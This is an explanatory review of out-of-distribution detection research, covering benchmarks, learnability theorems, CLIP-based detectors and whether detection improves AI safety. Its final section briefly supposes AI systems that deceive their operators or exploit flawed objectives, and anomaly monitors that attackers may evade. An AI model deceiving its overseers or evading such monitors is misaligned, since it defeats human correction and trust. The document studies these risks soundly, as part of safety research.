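| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

A detector that guessed at random would accept 95% of the OOD images, so every figure in the table is better than chance. Results also differ greatly between collections, which the averages don't show.

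Li and colleagues report similar failures in language. They tested a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and so did no better than guessing. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may well classify these pairs correctly, in which case they don't need to be flagged. On QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset, the model accepted 83% to 88% of pairs according to the paper's table, but more than 92% according to its main text.

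### What an oracle can find in the features

A detector can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because it uses them badly. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labeled features from normal and OOD images, then tested it on new images from the same two groups. Real detectors don't get labeled examples from the OOD group they are tested on, so Li and colleagues count the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC as irreducible error, caused by indistinguishable features.

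They also gave the Mahalanobis method a smaller advantage. Using normal and OOD images together, they found the directions in which the features vary most, and kept the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average across four ImageNet networks. They attribute the gain to removing irrelevant features, which add to the distance without helping to separate normal from OOD images.

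Suppose the ordinary Mahalanobis score reaches an AUROC of 75%, the version with selected directions 87% and the oracle 93%. Irrelevant features then account for the 12 points of error between the first two scores, indistinguishable features for the 7 points between the oracle and 100%, and other causes for the remaining 6. For the two vision transformers tested, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the error above the oracle's.

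Developers cannot remove the irrelevant features in advance, because a feature that is useless for detecting one kind of anomaly may be essential for another. With one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on textures and on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist.

However, "irreducible" is too strong. A linear oracle can only separate the groups with a flat boundary, while a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance gives a curved one. If the anomalies formed a ring around the normal data, a linear classifier would do little better than guessing, but distance from the centre would separate the groups perfectly. The oracle's error is therefore a limit only for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might achieve a lower error with the same features.

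In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap in 19 tests with classes absent from the networks' training data. A linear classifier trained on both normal data and the new class reached an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted to normal data alone matched it. The size of the gap varied widely. When Balachandran held out four kinds of document in turn, the Mahalanobis distance scored 86% to 94%, against 96% to 99% for the linear classifier. With forum posts about Mac hardware as the new class, every detector scored between 51% and 60%, while the linear classifier reached 88%.

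One apparent failure in that study came from a faulty test. A detector scored 32.6% on office memos, far below chance, because the network's training data included memos and the detector treated them as normal. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the score rose to 91.1%.

### Would a better measure of uncertainty help?

A single network may be confident only because its training happened to settle on one of many possible solutions. Bayesian methods and ensembles address this by averaging over several plausible networks. If *θ* stands for a network's weights and *H* for entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, the total uncertainty about the label *y* splits into two parts:

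*H*(E_θ[*p*(*y*|*x*, *θ*)]) = E_θ[*H*(*p*(*y*|*x*, *θ*))] + *I*(*y*; *θ*)

The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The second, called epistemic uncertainty, measures how much their predictions differ. Suppose one network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives the reverse. Their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.693. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.325, so the epistemic uncertainty is the remaining 0.368. If both had given "cat" 90%, it would be zero.

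Li and colleagues argue that disagreement among plausible networks measures doubt about which network is right, and that more normal data reduces this doubt. Many researchers expect the disagreement to grow away from the training data and so reveal unfamiliar inputs, but with unlimited data the networks would all agree even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues illustrated this by training a Bayesian last layer on fixed features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary single network.

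The experiment is a favourable case for their argument because one linear layer on fixed features has few ways to fit the same data, while a deep network has many more. Even a large amount of normal data determines a deep network's answers only for normal inputs, so several networks could agree on every cat and dog but disagree about an airplane. Whether they do depends on the architecture and the training. More data can weaken this signal, but the argument does not show that it must disappear in every kind of network.

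### Adding a class for everything else

The most direct fix is to add a class for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "unseen" class, and tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. The network correctly rejected many bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

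Two classes of outliers cover very little of what lies outside the known classes, and the earlier experiments with large, varied collections gave much better results. But the gains in those experiments were smallest on new classes close to the known ones, as with the hamsters. Li and colleagues conclude that an extra class works when its examples represent the anomalies a system will meet, and such examples are hard to collect for a car on a public road. Outlier Exposure also depends on representative examples, and it lowers accuracy on altered images.

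Dropping the classifier does not solve the problem in general either. Density models have their own failures, and *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves a "label blindness" theorem, which states that a detector trained without labels fails if its training task requires none of the information that determines the labels. For example, a network can learn to predict how far a portrait has been rotated without learning to recognise facial expressions. If the known classes are smiles and frowns, nothing in this training teaches it to detect a new expression.

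### What the learnability theorems prove

The limits are not specific to today's networks. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when any training procedure could be guaranteed to succeed using normal data alone. They score a detector *h* by

*R_α(h)* = (1 − *α*) *R_in(h)* + *α* *R_out(h)*

where *α* is the share of OOD inputs, *R_in* is the average loss on normal inputs and *R_out* the average loss on OOD inputs. The task is learnable if, as the normal data grow, some procedure gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector. It must do so for every combination of normal and OOD data under consideration, whatever the value of *α*.

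If Fang and colleagues allow every possible combination of normal and OOD inputs, the task is unlearnable, essentially because the two may overlap. Suppose half of all normal inputs and half of all OOD inputs are the same image. If OOD inputs make up 10% of the total, accepting that image as normal gives an error rate of 5%, and rejecting it gives 45%. If they make up 90%, the figures are reversed. Because the training data contain only normal inputs, they give no information about the mix, so no procedure can choose correctly in both cases.

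AUROC does not depend on the proportion of out-of-distribution inputs, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), the longer version of the paper, proves similar impossibility results for AUROC.

Fang and colleagues prove that detecting unfamiliar inputs can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Their theorem assumes that, for any given input, at least one available detector could reject it, and that detectors can accept infinitely many inputs. It also assumes that the detectors have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that they can sort into two groups in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a task can be learned.

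For fully connected networks, and for detectors that apply a softmax or energy score to them, the task without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A large enough network can then succeed, in effect by learning which inputs are normal and rejecting the rest. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^3,072 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a number with about 7,400 digits. The guarantee is therefore of little use for training sets of realistic size.

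Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by relaxing the criterion for success from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is sufficient for every distribution under consideration, while non-uniform learnability lets the necessary sample size depend on the distribution.

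| What one may assume about the data | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal and OOD inputs never overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
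| The same, and the normal data have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

When the minimum distance is known, a simple detector can accept everything within that distance of a training point. If the distance is 2 and the training points are 1, 4 and 9, it accepts −1 to 6 and 7 to 11. It never accepts an anomaly, but it would wrongly flag a normal input at 6.5. Such false alarms become rarer with more training points.

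Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove a conjecture of Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever a perfect detector exists. Their counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. This family has a VC dimension of only 1, but no finite sample of normal numbers can reveal which number is missing.

The positive results support far-OOD detection, where a gap between the groups is plausible. Fang and colleagues left near-OOD detection open, and the smoothness result gives one partial answer. However, most practical detectors measure distance in a network's features, and a classifier can remove a gap present in the original images. Photographs of dogs and cats are distinct, for example, but their features overlapped almost completely in Li and colleagues' three-class network.

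None of these theorems, nor a similar one in *GradPCA* (2025), proves that a detector must fail on the anomalies it encounters in practice. The *GradPCA* theorem, like the one by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, shows only that for any given detector there is some OOD distribution on which it does no better than guessing.

### How much do partial success and pretraining count?

Even a detector that accepts two thirds of anomalies can help a human reviewer choose which images to check first. If 100 of 1,000 images are OOD, a detector with the average MSP performance of the 14 networks flags about 34 of the OOD images and 45 of the normal ones. So 43% of the flagged images are OOD, compared with 10% of all the images. The detector would still be a poor way to block unfamiliar inputs, since it accepts about 66 of the 100 OOD images.

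Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, because a network with more varied features is more likely to have the ones a detector needs. MaxLogit wrongly accepts 80.4% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 model. But even with that model's features, the oracle had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six ordinary detection scores always did worse than the oracle, and much of the difference again came from irrelevant features.

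Some of the benefit of pretraining comes from training on the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Among 54 networks, the MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose almost in line with classification accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%, and then varied more. The AUROC jumped for networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet, which is the source of the ImageNet-OOD images.

Higher accuracy alone does not reliably make a classifier better at detecting inputs unlike its training data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested 21 detection methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently. As accuracy increased, average detection performance first rose and then fell.

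### Should a detector look for errors instead?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should reject the inputs a model gets wrong, whether or not they are out-of-distribution (OOD). They call these inputs "out-of-model-scope". This target avoids having to decide where a distribution ends, because each of the model's answers is either right or wrong. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%, with no particular step at which the images became OOD.

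They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD input and accepts every normal one. In the median of 18 tests with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because it accepted normal images that the classifier had mislabelled. It did worse with altered images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% depends on how many anomalies the test contains. Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 normal images wrong, and the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, which it can only get wrong. A perfect OOD detector then catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. If the test adds only 100 images of new classes, the detector catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%. So when unfamiliar inputs are rare, most errors may be on familiar inputs, which an OOD detector isn't designed to catch.

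The choice of target also changes which method looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 settings and found that the rankings for detecting OOD inputs differed from those for detecting errors. Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from several research fields on new classes, altered images and ordinary errors, and found that a plain softmax score performed best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced score that consistently beat softmax confidence at catching errors on familiar kinds of image, and concluded that OOD results do not reliably predict how well a score catches those errors.

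These findings answer part of Li and colleagues' criticism. Reflecting uncertainty about the label is a fault in an OOD score, but it often helps predict errors, which was already one of the two tasks that Hendrycks and Gimpel set for the MSP in 2016. The rest of the criticism still applies, because a dog that a network confidently classifies as a truck is an error as well as an OOD input, and changing the goal to error prediction does not add the missing information to the network's features.

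Guérin later co-wrote a paper that covers both unfamiliar inputs and model errors, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). It applies three kinds of monitor to a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the system is operating under the conditions its designers specified, such as an approved range of weather. The second looks for images that meet those conditions but differ from the training data. The third looks for signs that the model itself is failing, since it could give a wrong answer on an image that passes the first two checks.

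## What does "unfamiliar" mean for models trained on much of the web?

For a model trained on much of the web, "unfamiliar" usually means outside the task the user has set, because it is hard to say what lies outside the training data. A CIFAR-10 classifier learns ten classes from 50,000 images, which anyone can look through. CLIP learned to match pictures with texts from 400 million pairs, without a fixed list of classes. Its training data almost certainly includes pictures of most objects that a test might present as unknown. Outsiders cannot check this for many commercial models, because the developers do not publish the training data.

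### Pretraining as an aid to ordinary classifiers

The Berkeley group first studied pretraining when the training data were still public. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) pretrained networks on downsized ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned them on a smaller dataset. They compared how well these networks and networks trained from scratch detected anomalies, using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score. The anomalies included noise, textures and scenes.

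| Measure and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, from scratch | 91.5% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| AUROC, pretrained | 94.5% | 83.1% | 73.9% |
| AUPR, from scratch | 63.4% | 29.7% | 30.8% |
| AUPR, pretrained | 73.5% | 52.7% | 31.0% |

The gain from pretraining on CIFAR-100 is nearly as large as the gain from Outlier Exposure, but the gain on Tiny ImageNet is very small. Hendrycks and colleagues removed Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes from the pretraining data before that test, so the network had not seen the normal classes during pretraining. In the CIFAR tests it apparently had, since ImageNet contains many images of dogs and trucks. Removing 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 made little difference in the paper's robustness tests, but they do not report the same check for detection. They did make sure that none of the anomalies came from the pretraining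 images.

A year later, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on text in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020). They trained 11 classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then used the MSP to detect newsgroup posts, picture captions and other unrelated text. Four of the classifiers were Transformers, such as BERT and RoBERTa, pretrained on large amounts of text. At the threshold that caught 95% of the unrelated text, these four wrongly flagged between 30.5% and 43.0% of film reviews on average, while the seven older models flagged between 63.1% and 92.2%. On the newsgroup posts, RoBERTa had an AUROC of 90%. A classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 17%, so it was usually more confident about the posts than about film reviews.

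The amount of pretraining text cannot be the whole explanation. BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while GloVe, a set of word representations used in some of the older models, was trained on about 840 billion. RoBERTa had more pretraining text than BERT and was more accurate on film reviews, but it had a higher false alarm rate than the smaller version of BERT (43.0% against 33.0%).

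*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found that pretrained Transformers gave less robust representations than older models on noisy data. This finding limits the general claim in the 2020 paper's title but does not contradict the detection results.

In both Berkeley papers, "unfamiliar" still means unlike the data used for fine-tuning. A post about motorcycles is out-of-distribution for a film-review classifier even if the underlying model was pretrained on thousands of similar posts.

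### Detection from a list of names

CLIP makes it possible to skip the fine-tuning. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, call this zero-shot detection, because the detector needs no training images for the task. The user supplies the names of the known classes, and each name goes into a phrase such as "this is a photo of a dog". CLIP turns every phrase and the new image into feature vectors. The detector then computes the cosine similarity *s_i* between the image and each phrase, and its familiarity score is

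*S(x)* = max_i exp(*s_i*/*τ*) / Σ_j exp(*s_j*/*τ*)

This is the MSP with similarities in place of logits. Ming and colleagues call it maximum concept matching, or MCM, and usually set the temperature *τ* to 1. If the image resembles one phrase much more than the others, the model returns that class. Otherwise the detector flags the image.

The scores look odd because CLIP's similarities differ so little. With three classes, a familiar image might have similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18, and so score 0.358. An unfamiliar image with similarities of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.22 would score 0.337. Both scores are close to one third, the lowest possible value, but the familiar image still scores higher. When the similarities are this close together, the score is roughly (1 + the top similarity's lead over the average)/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. ODIN measures almost the same lead at a high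 temperature.

That lead is more useful than the top similarity alone. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the normal data and the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, MCM accepted 42.7% of anomalies, compared with 69.1% without the softmax. In ordinary classifiers, however, skipping the softmax often helps. According to Ming and colleagues, this is because standard classification training already pushes the correct logit far above the others, while CLIP's training leaves the similarities close together.

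MCM's average AUROC on ImageNet was 91.5% with the larger version of CLIP. Training a final classification layer on CLIP's features raised classification accuracy from 73.3% to 84.1%. With that layer, the MSP's AUROC was only 85.7%, but the energy score's was 93.5%. So training on the task can still improve detection if it is paired with a suitable score.

In a test with ten ImageNet classes as normal and 20 similar classes as anomalies, such as dogs against wolves, MCM accepted 5.0% of the anomalies, compared with 78.3% for the Mahalanobis distance on CLIP's image features. This test is more informative than the one on Stanford Cars, where MCM accepted only 0.08% of anomalies, because the anomalies there were plants, scenes and textures, which few detectors would mistake for cars.

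### Adding names for everything else

A list of known classes gives CLIP no way to express that an image shows something else. In an early remedy, the user also supplied the names of the expected anomalies, which Ming and colleagues consider unrealistic in most applications. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, instead take thousands of words from WordNet, the lexical database. Their method, NegLabel, compares each noun and adjective with the known class names and keeps the 10,000 least similar. The familiarity score is the known classes' share of the total:

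*S(x)* = Σ_known exp(*s_i*/*τ*) / (Σ_known exp(*s_i*/*τ*) + Σ_negative exp(*s_j*/*τ*))

Here *τ* is 0.01, which magnifies small differences. A photo of a sled dog might have similarities of 0.30 to "husky", 0.29 to "malamute", and 0.20 and 0.18 to two negative words. Its score is above 0.999, although a softmax over the two breeds alone would give "husky" only 0.73. An unfamiliar image with similarities of 0.22 and 0.20 to the breeds and 0.27 and 0.19 to the negative words scores 0.008. Because the score adds up the probabilities of the known classes, confusion between breeds doesn't lower it as it does the MSP.

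The negative words are a textual form of Outlier Exposure, except that they leave the model's weights alone. As with images, both the choice and the number matter. These are the results for ImageNet, with NegLabel splitting its words into 100 groups and averaging the scores:

| Negative words | AUROC | Anomalies accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (MCM) | 90.8% | 43.9% |
| 1,000 least similar | 91.6% | 36.1% |
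| 10,000 at random | 92.0% | 34.7% |
| 10,000 least similar | 94.2% | 25.4% |
| 50,000 least similar | 92.7% | 31.7% |

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of more words by counting matches. Suppose a negative word matches a familiar image 1% of the time and an unfamiliar one 1.2% of the time. With 1,000 words, the expected counts are 10 and 12, a gap of only about 0.6 standard deviations. With 10,000 words, they are 100 and 120, about two standard deviations apart. The calculation assumes the words are independent and equally useful. In practice, a longer list includes more synonyms and more words close to the known classes, which is why 50,000 words did worse.

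The gain also depends on the type of anomaly. NegLabel cut the share of iNaturalist images accepted from 32.2% to 1.9%, but the share of texture images fell only from 58.5% to 43.6%. WordNet has many names for plants, which probably helped with iNaturalist. The rule for selecting negative labels could hurt on near-OOD images, since it tends to discard "wolf" when "dog" is a known class. With 100 ImageNet classes as normal and ten others as anomalies, NegLabel still accepted 40.2% of the anomalies, compared with 60.0% for MCM.

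*NegAS* (2026) extends the idea to object detection. A language model receives the names of the known classes and generates candidate words, and the method again keeps the words least similar to those names.

High averages for CLIP-based detectors can be misleading. These tests include the mislabelled images in Places and Textures, and a CLIP score with a good average can still fail on some kinds of normal data.

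### When the model already knows the outliers

Ming and colleagues define OOD relative to the user's class names, regardless of what the model saw in pretraining. This is sensible for someone who wants to sort photographs of dogs and reject everything else. But if CLIP rejects a wolf, it may do so because it learned what wolves look like from thousands of captioned photographs. The result is then weak evidence that CLIP would reject an object nobody had photographed before it was trained, such as a new kind of factory defect.

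Benchmarks for ordinary classifiers try to prevent this kind of leakage by keeping training and test classes apart. The rule is that a classifier trains only on normal images, but Zhang and colleagues list CLIP and DINOv2 as exceptions. Removing only the test pictures from the training data would leave other pictures of the same objects, so a proper check would remove whole classes and train again, as the Berkeley researchers did with Tiny ImageNet's classes in 2019. For CLIP, that would mean filtering 400 million image-text pairs and repeating the training, the step that takes the most compute.

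### OODBench: common objects that models miss

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) study vision-language models that answer questions about pictures, and argue that these models have no clear boundary between known and unknown categories. They therefore drop class lists and call an object in a picture OOD if it has little to do with the main subject of the scene or appears in an unusual form. A fork, for example, can be OOD in one photograph but not in another.

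To find such cases, they took labelled pictures from two collections of everyday photographs and two of driving scenes. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, scored how well each object's name matched its picture. A pair became a candidate if its score was below 0.05 or if another name scored higher, and people checked a sample of the candidates. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. Each object appears in two questions, one asking whether it is in the picture and the other asking whether it is not, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows the accuracy of five of the ten models tested.

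| Model | Normal pairs | Pairs only one scorer flagged | Pairs both scorers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Lin and colleagues write that every model's accuracy falls from each group to the next, but Qwen2.5-VL did better on the last group than on the middle one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the last group to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on normal pairs to 78.1%.

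Their theory helps to show what the benchmark selects. For a perfectly trained model of CLIP's type, the match score for a given picture rises with the pointwise mutual information between picture *x* and caption *c*:

PMI(*x*, *c*) = log [*p(x, c)* / (*p(x)* *p(c)*)]

This score measures how much more likely the caption becomes given the picture. Suppose 1% of all captions mention a fork. If half the captions for a close-up of a fork mention it, the score is log 50, or 3.9. If only 2% of the captions for a dinner party photograph mention the fork at its edge, the score is log 2, or 0.7. A low score can therefore mean that people seldom mention the object when describing such pictures, even if the pictures are common in the training data.

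These pairs may therefore be difficult rather than unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues estimate that pairs selected by the same rules overlap by no more than 5% with the training data of 49 of 50 open models. For closed models, they rely on the fall in accuracy, which small or half-hidden objects would also cause. OODBench also does not test detection, because it records whether an answer is right, not whether the model could have signalled doubt. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

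### Three questions about a prompt

With language models, "out-of-distribution" can refer to an unusual prompt, a prompt the model will probably answer wrongly, or a request outside the permitted task, such as a question to a bank's customer service model that isn't about the bank's services.

| Request | Unusual text? | Wrong answer likely? | Outside the task? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A simple question about mortgages, in rhyming verse | Yes | No | No |
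| An ordinary question about a fee missing from the bank's documents | No | Yes | No |
| A request for a pancake recipe | No | No | Yes |

Accuracy tests in the 2020 Berkeley paper show that an unusual source may matter little. Hendrycks and colleagues trained BERT on transcribed telephone calls to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 81.4% of the time on new calls and 82.3% on letters, so flagging every letter as unfamiliar would have been pointless. The same change of source can also harm one model and leave another unaffected, so a detector that examines only the text cannot predict which model will fail. In another test, several models learned to rate how similar two image captions were, and then rated captions of videos. The correlation with the correct ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect, fell from 75.7 to 38.3 for one older network but stayed at about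 94 for RoBERTa.

A model's output probabilities predict wrong answers better than they detect unusual text. Plaut and colleagues showed that these probabilities can rank correct multiple-choice answers above wrong ones. Free-form answers are harder to score this way because a model may split its probability between two wordings of the same correct answer. Li and colleagues tested a sentence-pair model that was 96.3% accurate on its usual data, but its confidence barely helped to detect pairs from other datasets.

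A model's internal activations may hold more information, but a detector still has to find it. In Balachandran's 2026 study, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples recognised forum posts on a new subject from features that were almost useless to detectors fitted only to normal text. This result concerns recognising new subjects, so it does not show whether activations can reveal a wrong answer.

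The operator's rules determine whether a request is outside the permitted task, so no measure of probability or unfamiliarity can settle it alone. The pancake recipe is ordinary text with an easy answer. The bank would do better to write down what the assistant may discuss and train a classifier on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. This is the text version of adding a class for "everything else", and it can fail in the same way when customers ask for something unlike any of the examples.

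## Does detecting unfamiliar inputs make AI systems safer?

A detector prevents harm only if a person or another part of the system responds well to its alarms. Metrics such as AUROC don't measure that response, so benchmark results alone cannot show that detection makes a system safer. Researchers have still presented detection as safety work since 2016, and the list of harms it might prevent has grown from wrong diagnoses to include AI systems that deceive their operators.

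### From cleaning robots to existential risk

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five research problems about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. One is how systems behave in conditions unlike their training data. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. If the robot learned its job in a factory, it might use cleaning materials that are too harsh for an office, or wash an office pet with soap because it has never encountered a pet. The paper also describes a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody checks it, and an agent that overloads a power grid because it misjudges how much electricity a region needs.

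Amodei and colleagues wanted a model to perform well under new conditions where possible, and otherwise to recognise that it was performing badly and act cautiously or ask a person. They also wanted statistical assurances about how often such failures happen, which an AUROC on a few test sets does not provide. They considered small accidents a very concrete threat but found the risk of larger ones harder to gauge.

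Four months later, Hendrycks and Gimpel cited that paper in the introduction to their softmax baseline. They warned that classifiers often fail silently, with high confidence, which could cause serious accidents. They also worried that unflagged wrong diagnoses could hold back machine learning in medicine. But they linked AI safety to estimating when a model is wrong, which is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs.

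The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, helped fund the research on Outlier Exposure. It had also supported Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Yet the introduction to the Outlier Exposure paper gives everyday reasons for detecting anomalies, such as finding unknown diseases, noticing failed sensors and discovering new astronomical phenomena. The grant shows that a funder concerned with safety valued the work, but it is not evidence that the method prevents accidents.

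*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It placed anomaly detection under monitoring, along with calibrated and honest outputs and the search for hidden functions inside a model. The paper compared the operators of future AI systems to those of nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, who need early warning of hazards. It also called for detectors that would catch new kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks or research on novel weapons, then trigger a fail-safe and alert a person.

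Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, extend the claim to existential risks, which could permanently limit humanity's potential. They suggest that anomaly detection might reveal deception, undesirable new goals or attempts to exploit a flawed objective. An advanced detector could serve as an "AI watchdog" that gives ample warning of rogue systems. It might also flag suspicious shipments of weapons components or scan hospitals for new biological hazards. They describe most of these uses as things detectors "could possibly" do.

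By 2022, "anomaly" could mean a pet in an office, a cyberattack or a change in an AI system's goals. Experiments on photographs of unfamiliar objects are directly relevant to detecting the pet, but only distantly relevant to detecting the other two.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also make an indirect case for this research. They cite an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development, so it helps to have safety methods ready by then. After a crisis, regulators might also require anomaly detectors if the detectors were simple and reliable enough. This argument could hold even if today's detectors don't prevent accidents, but only if the research produces one good enough to require. That is in doubt because results are weak on new classes close to the known ones.

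The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) pairs specific causes of distribution shift with specific safety problems, and argues that methods for handling the shift can help with the safety problem. When the shift and the safety problem have matching definitions, researchers can use methods developed for either one on the other. Because a match shows only where a method might apply, researchers still need to test whether it reduces harm there.

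### From a hazard to a safe outcome

For a detector to prevent harm, the hazard must look unusual, the detector must flag it, someone or something must act on the alarm, and that action must be safe. The chance that all this happens is

*P*(unusual) × *P*(flagged | unusual) × *P*(acted on | flagged) × *P*(safe | acted on)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If all four are 90%, the product is only about 66%. The usual benchmarks measure flagging alone.

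Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Suppose a system fails on 1% of its inputs, all of them unfamiliar. A detector that turned 95% of those failures into safe outcomes would cut the failure rate to 0.05%, raising reliability from 2 nines to 3.3. A detector that caught only a third of them would raise it to about 2.2. A third is roughly the average result for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) in Li and colleagues' tests of ImageNet classifiers.

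### Does the hazard look unusual?

Many of the hazards in these papers need not involve an unusual input.

| Hazard | What might be unusual about it |
| --- | --- |
| A cleaning robot meets its first pet | The input |
| A medical classifier gets a difficult case wrong | Perhaps nothing, since difficult cases can be common |
| A user seeks help with a cyberattack | The purpose, though the request may resemble ordinary programming |
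| A piece of jewellery makes a face-recognition system admit an intruder | One detail of the picture, and the network's response to it |
| An AI system deceives its operators | The reason for the output, though the output may look normal |

The pet is the only clear case for a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Difficult cases need a good predictor of errors, and Guérin and colleagues found that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors on familiar images. Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. For example, BERT handled letters as well as the telephone calls it had trained on.

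### Will the detector flag it?

Detectors often miss new objects that resemble known ones, and they can miss even inputs that differ obviously from the training data. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that anomaly detectors for large images still could not reliably flag unfamiliar kinds of random noise. They attributed this to the features that networks learn, which are often poorly suited to detecting anomalies absent from training.

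Misuse is even harder to detect, because the person responsible may be trying to hide it. A detector tuned for natural anomalies can fail on inputs that someone has deliberately made to look familiar. Hendrycks and colleagues expected malicious users to use AI to evade detection, too. A detector's high score on photographs of unfamiliar animals is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a determined attacker.

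### Can anyone handle the alarms?

Operators who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore every alarm, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted detectors that catch most hazards and rarely raise false alarms. This is difficult when hazards are rare, because even a 5% false-alarm rate can mean that nearly every alarm is false.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that better anomaly detectors can reduce alarm fatigue. This is true when a better detector replaces a worse one, but an operator who had no detector will receive more alarms, however good the detector is.

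An alarm is also easier to handle if it comes with an explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that detectors could help locate an anomaly, trace its origin and judge whether it is dangerous or a nuisance. Most detectors in this line of research output only a score. Anomaly segmentation also shows where the anomaly is, but not whether an object on the road is a rock or a paper bag.

### What happens after an alarm?

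When a detector flags an unfamiliar input, the natural response is to ask a person, but that requires time and a clear question. Amodei and colleagues recognised both difficulties in 2016. A person can be asked to check a classifier's label, but when the output is more complex, such as a long transcript, it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time to ask.

The system then needs a cautious action it can take alone. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, because they know about that danger in advance. A power grid can fail in many more ways, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a rule for each one.

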